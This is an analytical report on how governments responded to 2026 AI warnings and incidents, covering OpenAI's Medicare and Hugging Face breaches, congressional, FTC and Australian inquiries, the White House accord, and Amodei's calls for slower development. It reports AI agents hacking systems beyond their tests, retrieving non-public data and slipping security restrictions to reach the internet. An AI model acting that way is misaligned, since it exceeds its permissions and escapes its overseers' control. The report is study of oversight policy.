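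The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face attack but took much longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

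OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had told the public by 24 September, about 14 weeks after the event. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have found out about the breach without the company's email. OpenAI had found the breach while reviewing old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had detected itself. The attack also prompted Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it found no Australian cases.

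Officials can verify a break-in more easily than a claim about a model's abilities, but they often depend on the developer to look for the evidence and pass it on. Incidents are therefore less independent of developers than they first appear. OpenAI's technical report is also a capability warning, since it tells companies to treat attacks by coordinated agents as a "credible near-term threat".

### Senator Hawley's inquiry

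Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack by requesting information. House members asked OpenAI for internal logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. In a letter to Sam Altman, he asked 16 questions and demanded answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

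Hawley wrote his letter 50 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack but only 14 days after Wijk and colleagues published their findings. He cited "new, disturbing evidence" and used their figures, so the outside investigation probably prompted the letter more directly than OpenAI's admission in July.

Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk points out that Wijk and colleagues did not establish when the company found out. OpenAI's own report partly supports Hawley. It says that security staff let a test continue on 27 June after tracing suspicious activity to it. But it also says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

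In the same week, on 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was resigning because AI companies cared more about beating one another than about safety. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Business Standard, suggested that legislators were responding to his warning as well as to the attack. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley used recent warnings about threats to human existence to strengthen his case. Because he relied on both the attack and the warnings, his inquiry is a poor test of whether incidents influence policy more than warnings do.

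Other legislators went further. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, cited the attack when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

Hawley's inquiry appears to have produced no public findings by early December. He is set to lose the chair because Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes. Most entries for the last week of November in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations are about the chief executive of Nvidia, the chip company, which suggests that attention had already shifted. When the inquiry began, Mother Jones, whose parent company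 is suing OpenAI, dismissed it as a "mild concession" to public opposition.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Hugging Face attack had been public for ten weeks by then. Days before the FTC's confirmation, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's and the Census Bureau's. The timing suggests that these disclosures started the investigation but does not prove it.

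The FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, so the disclosure could not have prompted them, according to the timing given by an anonymous source in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Walker (2026) reported the same order of events for Axios in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The other accounts are less precise but consistent with this. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the investigation opened in the summer, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say it opened "earlier this year".

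It is unclear what started the investigation. If it opened in early summer, it followed the Mythos announcement and perhaps the June export ban, but no public evidence connects it with either. The FTC had questioned OpenAI about its security practices in 2023, so the agency may not have needed a new reason to investigate.

The break-ins probably influenced what the FTC asked for. Engadget reported that by mid-October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and information about their privacy policies. A consumer protection investigation could easily have asked only about marketing and privacy, so the questions about incidents are the part most likely to have been added because of the break-ins.

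An investigation under existing law also suited the White House. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reported that President Trump had called warnings about AI a "HOAX" and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in if we have to". His meeting with company leaders on 29 September produced a voluntary accord but no new regulation. The FTC can seek civil penalties, but *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted on 1 October that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

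### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Australia moved much faster. By 24 September, about five days after the prime minister's office heard of the breach, the government had launched a "rapid review", according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). Three days later, the head of a parliamentary inquiry into AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The inquiry's hearings that October covered copyright as well as the breach.

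Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon, who began by apologising on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon also said OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to a more recent hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. At least in that case, the company's conduct had improved before Australia passed any law.

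On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harm by its AI systems.

The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), which is weaker than many headlines implied. Albanese went further, saying national standards due by the end of the year would require companies to report incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so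 the new duties were not yet law in early December.

These proposals fit the breach closely. The recommendation lists "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" among the things companies might have to report, and a deadline would address OpenAI's delay of at least four weeks between recording the breach and reporting it. The possible new offence also responds to the lack of a federal police investigation. The police said they had not opened one because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether OpenAI's agent broke existing law.

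Region (2026) reported that in 2025 the same government had dropped a plan for ten mandatory rules on AI. The change after September therefore looks like a reversal, though it may have begun earlier. Earlier in 2026, Albanese had announced a new office to coordinate AI policy. Information Age wrote that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for safety legislation, which suggests that some ministers already wanted such legislation.

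The tabled messages also show that the prospect of publicity can affect officials before anything is public. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to do so. The review might have gone ahead without that worry, but staff treated OpenAI's email as more than a technical matter.

### Speed, legal force and precision

| What became public | First official response | Strongest later response | Binding on developers? |
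|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers, 13 November 2025 | House committee's letter, after 13 days | Hearing, after 34 days | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 (US response) | Meeting with bank chiefs, the same day | Executive Order 14409, after 56 days | No |
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, 21 July | House request for logs, within five weeks | FTC subpoenas, after about 12 weeks, in an investigation already under way | Yes, but only to supply information |
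| Medicare breach, by 24 September | Rapid review, by 24 September | Acceptance of 18 recommendations, after about seven weeks | Not yet |

Incidents did not generally produce faster responses than announcements did. The Australian review was quick, but so were the American meeting with bank chiefs and the British talks, which followed the Mythos announcement within five days. Hawley took almost as long to send a letter about Hugging Face as Trump took to sign an executive order after Mythos. The private briefings before 7 April may partly explain the speed of the responses to Mythos.

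Incidents also did not clearly lead to more binding measures. The toughest American act of the year, the export ban of 12 June, came before any of these break-ins was public. The FTC's subpoenas are compulsory but only require companies to hand over information. Australia's plans could become the strongest response to an incident if parliament passes them.

The break-ins drew more specific government responses than the Mythos announcement did. After the announcement, officials outside the United States mostly repeated their usual advice, while the American order dealt with early access and repairs. After the break-ins, legislators asked when OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour and why it had not stopped the tests, and Australian officials proposed reporting deadlines. Officials can ask to see the record of an incident and propose a rule to address any delay or missed alarm they find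 in it.

The seriousness of the break-ins does not explain which government did more. The Hugging Face attack was far more sophisticated than the Australian breaches, which Kwon described as "not super sophisticated". Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, according to HeadTopics, yet it led to the more ambitious plans.

The American government sites offer a more revealing comparison because the developer was the same and the disclosures came within days of each other. OpenAI said its models had reached only public information on the American sites, whereas they had obtained non-public data in Australia, so Australia had more reason to complain. Australians also value Medicare highly. But the most important difference may have been that Australia's government was willing to regulate and Trump was not.

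### Had earlier warnings prepared officials?

One objection to this comparison is that by July, officials had already heard for months that AI models could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as OpenAI's agents had now done. Those warnings may have helped officials understand the incidents, in which case some of the credit for the response belongs to Anthropic's announcement.

Australia provides some evidence for this. On 28 April, The Australian Financial Review's *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (2026) cited Mythos in arguing for mandatory disclosure and pre-release vetting of models. A version of the later reporting proposal was in print five months before the public heard about Medicare. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

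However, Australia still had no reporting duty for such incidents when OpenAI's email arrived in September, and its government was only considering one in October. The warnings may have prepared officials, but had not yet persuaded them to impose a duty. The breach then gave supporters of regulation a domestic victim and a clear example of late reporting, a sequence that fits Kingdon's account.

The American record gives the objection less support. Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers in November 2025 came before the Mythos warning, and the Hugging Face attack came after it. If the warning had made Congress more willing to act, the second incident should have produced a stronger response. Instead, both led mainly to letters and questions, though Sanders's bill was more drastic than anything members proposed at the December hearing. The cases differ, since the first involved foreign spies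 misusing a model and the second a company losing control of its own agents. But the second was arguably the stronger reason to regulate developers, and Congress had still passed no law in response when members left to campaign for the midterm elections.

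## Developers' calls for slower development and the White House accord

While members of Congress were questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders of the largest AI companies began asking governments to help slow the industry down, including their own companies. Anthropic had warned in April about what one model could do, but the warnings of autumn 2026 were about the speed of development. Several included detailed requests, so we can compare those requests with what officials granted.

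### GPT-6 Astra and the June testing process

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach "Critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber danger. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it said it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, it began giving selected customers a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

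These capability warnings were much like Anthropic's in April but dealt mainly with OpenAI's own precautions. OpenAI separately asked the government for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September.

Astra was an obvious candidate for the early-access process that Executive Order 14409 had created in June, because its developer had rated its cyber capabilities at the top of the scale. It is unclear whether Astra went through that process, but there was time. The framework was due by 1 August, and on 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House to end the confusion over how the government would treat frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Astra's release began 30 days after that meeting, and 30 days is the longest period of access the order allows.

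But participation was voluntary, the threshold was classified, and, as Nolan's title indicates, the administration did not publish its rules. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, but under Britain's own arrangements with OpenAI. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Washington's main response to the Mythos warning applied to Astra, the next model whose developer gave a comparable warning.

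### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Dario Amodei made the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

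In that second reason, the attack deserves more weight than the forecast, because outside investigators had documented the attack, while the 6 to 12 months was Amodei's own guess about future models. RAND's researchers trust forecasts with specific timeframes least. Amodei also wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

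He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so governments would have to help.
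3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one form the limits might take. A model that reached a set capability level would have to meet specific safety conditions before its developer could train it further or release it. Mengesha and colleagues' criticisms of "if a model can do X, then we do Y" commitments also apply here.

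Amodei was not the first to use the phrase. His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, so some of the pressure for slower development came from staff. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction.

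### From rejection to an accord

President Trump at first dismissed the idea. By 14 September, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the AI race "wins". The next day, Altman and Amodei, the leaders of two American companies, sought international attention to AI's dangers by briefing the UN Security Council.

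On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. China called it simply an AI dialogue. The announcement resembles Amodei's third step, and he later praised it. However, Trump and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI in May, four months before the essay. The incident channel is newer and would be a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but it came with a long-planned visit, so it is hard to credit to any one warning.

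Four days later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's answer to a series of AI safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

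Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. The order was binding on agencies, unlike the accord, which was voluntary for companies.

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton was already director of national intelligence, the president's chief intelligence adviser, who oversees 18 agencies, as Jornal do Comércio's *Trump anuncia acordo sobre autorregulação da IA* (2026) explains. In May, the intelligence agencies had tried to take model testing away from the Commerce Department, so his appointment may have strengthened their position. Trump had also spoken of a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety,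 without naming its members or explaining how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### What the accord contains

The one-page accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

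Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which sets out four layers of control within each company:

- Internal controls would monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls would cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
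- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside would assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Under the accord's first layer, companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done this during tests that became public from July onwards. Neither Anthropic's April announcement nor Trump's June order was about that danger, so the break-ins very probably influenced the text. The outside evaluators resemble the first step in the essay Amodei had published 17 days earlier, but the accord contains no limit on the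 speed of development, which was the essay's main point.

The accord may have omitted a limit on the pace of development because Zuckerberg, Nvidia and Trump were unlikely to all sign a document that included one. Zuckerberg had implied in mid-September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires.

### Why nobody can enforce it

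Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applied the same standard to the accord and found that nothing in it legally compels a company to change its behaviour.

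No statute or executive order backs the accord. Its central sentence begins "we believe each company should", and Martin observes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove a company has broken such a promise. The accord names no official to check compliance and sets no penalty. Business Standard adds that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company would choose its own evaluator, whose findings would go to a committee of the company's board.

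Martin's other objection is that the accord does not change companies' financial incentives. A company will divert staff and computing power from making its models more capable only if safety failures cost it more than falling behind.

Londono (2026) offers a more hopeful reading in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono argues that public pledges may allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish companies that break them. The commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertises an audit it never carried out.

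This route depends on finding a clear promise in the text. The best candidate is near the end, where the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Martin does not discuss that sentence, which is firmer than the passage he criticises. A company could still satisfy it with a weak audit, because the accord doesn't define a good one. The commission might punish a company that had no outside evaluator, but would find it much harder to act against one whose evaluator saw very little.

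Martin considers the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Biden's executive order later turned much of the list of tests in those commitments into a reporting duty. This offers supporters of regulation some encouragement, although it happened under a president who wanted to regulate.

### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the developers renewed their call for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord and the incident channel with China but wrote that it was "now time to take further steps". He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. This time, he set out five principles for a federal law.

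Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that they would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.

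The remaining two principles deal with speed. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Regulators could also block the training or release of any model above a certain capability level if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei wanted the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

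Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff from improving capabilities to working on safety. It continued smaller experiments. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security restrictions and reached the internet. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

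Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on better models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to require. The difference illustrates his case for legislation, since a company that waits alone lets its competitors catch up. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

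Altman and Brockman published their own essay hours later. They wanted shared safety standards and a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, using the term for AI far beyond human ability. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", they wrote, something far beyond our understanding might also be beyond our control. Their limit would be harder to put into law than Amodei's 60-day waiting period, because officials have no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people a model is.

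That day, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

Anthropic also issued a more traditional capability warning on 30 November, disclosing that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, which are meant to protect private data for decades. According to VandeHei and Allen, the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. This was the first organised response to the disclosure.

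### What developers asked for and what they got

| Request | Official response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every frontier company, required by government (Amodei, September and November) | The accord recommends an outside auditor or evaluator. It does not require one or guarantee access like an employee's. |
| Government help for companies to coordinate, including relief from antitrust law (Amodei, September) | The signatories agreed to meet regularly. The accord contains no antitrust exemption. |
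| Coordination with China on safety (Amodei, September) | An incident channel and a dialogue, based on an agreement made in May |
| Mandatory national safety rules (OpenAI, September) | None |
| Risk assessments and independent tests required by law (Amodei, November) | None. Testing under the June order is voluntary. |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next (Amodei, November) | None |
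| Power to block training or release for safety reasons (Amodei, November) | No new power. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement. |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people (Altman and Brockman, November) | None |

The November requests were only days old, so it is too early to tell much from those rows about how officials will respond. The September requests are a fairer test, and there officials gave the developers something where the request needed no law and put no duty on any company. Martin thinks companies could plausibly take Trump's signature as a hint that antitrust enforcers would leave safety talks alone, but a hint would not protect them if a later administration disagreed.

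The administration's refusal to create a power to block models is odd given the June export ban, which in effect took two Anthropic models off the market. Amodei was asking for a similar power, but with published thresholds and independent tests. The administration had opposed formal licensing but kept the option of acting case by case.

VandeHei and Allen summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of such rules but businesses with many small custom models cannot. Others thought the plan too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected to Amodei's assumption that good safeguards and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and called the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully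 inadequate".

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The most drastic proposal in Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They unveiled their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September. According to Roll Call, it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

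The bill uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's 2023 order, so even GPT-4, released in early 2023, would probably have exceeded it. It also bans systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. That ban might cover models already in use, depending on how officials defined deception.

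Sanders built his argument on the developers' own words. He told reporters that if "the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This is good evidence that the warnings gave a legislator an argument. It also shows that companies have little control over how others use their warnings, because Amodei had explicitly rejected a halt. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

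### Congress after the midterms

By 4 December, a month after Democrats won both chambers, several bills and drafts were circulating, some with bipartisan support, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The main proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach.

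Legislators had not agreed on which of these ideas to put into a final bill, whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new committee to handle AI. Trump was still hostile to anything that might hold the industry back. He can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Democrats will need many Republican votes or his consent.

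Amodei backed three narrower bills that had a better chance of passing soon. They would tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips, and one would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The Business Times reported that legislators were negotiating to include the bills in defence legislation that had to pass by the end of the year. The bills deal with China's access to computing power and would not restrict how American companies build or test their models.

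### Warnings, votes and data centres

The developers' warnings were similar before and after the election, but the prospects for a law improved afterward. The Business Times attributes the improvement to the Democratic victories and to growing public concern about security and the economic effects of AI. This suggests that the election did more than the warnings to change what Congress could pass. The evidence is limited, however, because Congress had little time to legislate between Amodei's first essay and election day, and many members were away campaigning.

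The warnings may also have contributed to the election result, but the reporting doesn't measure whether they did. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats.

Anger over data centres is one of those reasons, at least in some places. People living near them worry about electricity bills, water and noise, which have little to do with whether a model can break into a network. The safety warnings and the break-ins explain the leading proposals much better than this anger does, because the proposals that the Associated Press listed in December are about testing, incidents and control, not power prices or where companies may build. The White House did ask Congress to prevent surging electricity costs in its March 2026 framework, and voters angry about data centres may have helped to elect some of the members who will vote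 on the proposals.

The autumn warnings do not fully explain the list either. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, records that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in early June, and that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act at about the same time. Members who wanted a federal law in December could therefore work from texts that predated the Hugging Face attack and both of Amodei's essays.

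Events unrelated to model safety were also pushing Congress towards action. According to the Associated Press, urgency grew in early December after two hearings about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, which legislators feared could have helped China get more powerful chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the conduct of Huang, who had signed the accord on self-policing nine weeks earlier, as proof that technology executives cannot police themselves.

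## Experiments and polls on how legislators and the public respond

Nobody can observe what the government would have done in April 2026 without the Mythos announcement. Experiments can measure a message's effect by sending it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with people who didn't receive it, so that any later difference must come from the message or from chance. Political scientists have run such experiments on state legislators and the public, but none tested a company's warnings about a particular model.

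### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 of them. Each office received one of six versions of the email (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). The email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank, and it stressed either technological competition or ethics.

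*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes emails sent to legislators. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The expert version offered neutral facts and fact sheets. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

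Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% (their later essay says 30%). They concluded that stories and expert information work equally well. The ethical and economic versions also did about equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

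These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 13.4%, so most offices would still have ignored the email.

Even attending the webinar shows only attention, the lowest of the four levels of policy influence. A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious. Attendance is better evidence of interest because it takes more time, but a legislator can attend and leave unconvinced. To find an effect on policy, researchers would have to follow the same offices and compare the bills they sponsored and the votes they cast.

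The results may also be out of date, because the emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when legislators might have heard little about AI from anyone else. Party affiliation may also matter more now. *How new issues become polarized*, which surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states, begins by noting that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan but that later developments have put this in doubt.

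The experiment makes the *WarGames* account a little more believable, because it confirms that a story can get a policymaker's attention. But stories and expert information did almost equally well in the experiment, whereas the film apparently succeeded after Willis Ware's expert warnings had failed for years. The film may have worked mainly because it reached the president.

### Fear of catastrophe and concern about present harms

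Critics of the 2023 extinction warnings objected that they would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

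Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic: AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

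The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest that the headlines distracted them from those harms. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few such results were likely to appear by chance. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses, this one narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

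People who read a frightening headline evidently do not stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short time it takes to finish a survey. However, participants could give every danger the top score, while governments have limited staff and money and have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A survey of individuals cannot detect or explain changes like the 2025 shift by Britain's testing institute away from questions such as bias.

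### Attention in Congress and the press

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether public attention to AI leads members of Congress to pay more attention to it. The study compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, using statistical models to test whether a rise in one group's attention helped predict a later rise in another's.

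Schiff (2022) found in his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, that public attention to AI predicted attention in Congress, and that this link was stronger than any other between the public, the press and Congress. But when he divided the messages by subject, the relationship held only for AI's economic side, not for ethics or competition with other countries. Ethics came up in 28% of Congress members' messages on AI and only 5% of the public's, so members may have taken the subject from specialists instead. Schiff concluded that the early American AI agenda was still driven mainly by experts.

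Schiff warns that his methods provide little evidence about causes. The same news might prompt both groups to write about AI, with ordinary users posting sooner. His data include the weeks around the GPT-2 announcement of February 2019, but he did not examine the announcement separately. None of his three categories was AI safety, which he says became a more popular framing later. The press may also matter more in other countries. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden in the ChatGPT era, cites evidence that traditional news media still do much to set the agenda there.

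*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, including those at which Altman and Amodei appeared. It groups the witnesses' statements into recurring themes. This can show which ideas industry brought to the hearings, but not what senators would have discussed if no company had issued a warning.

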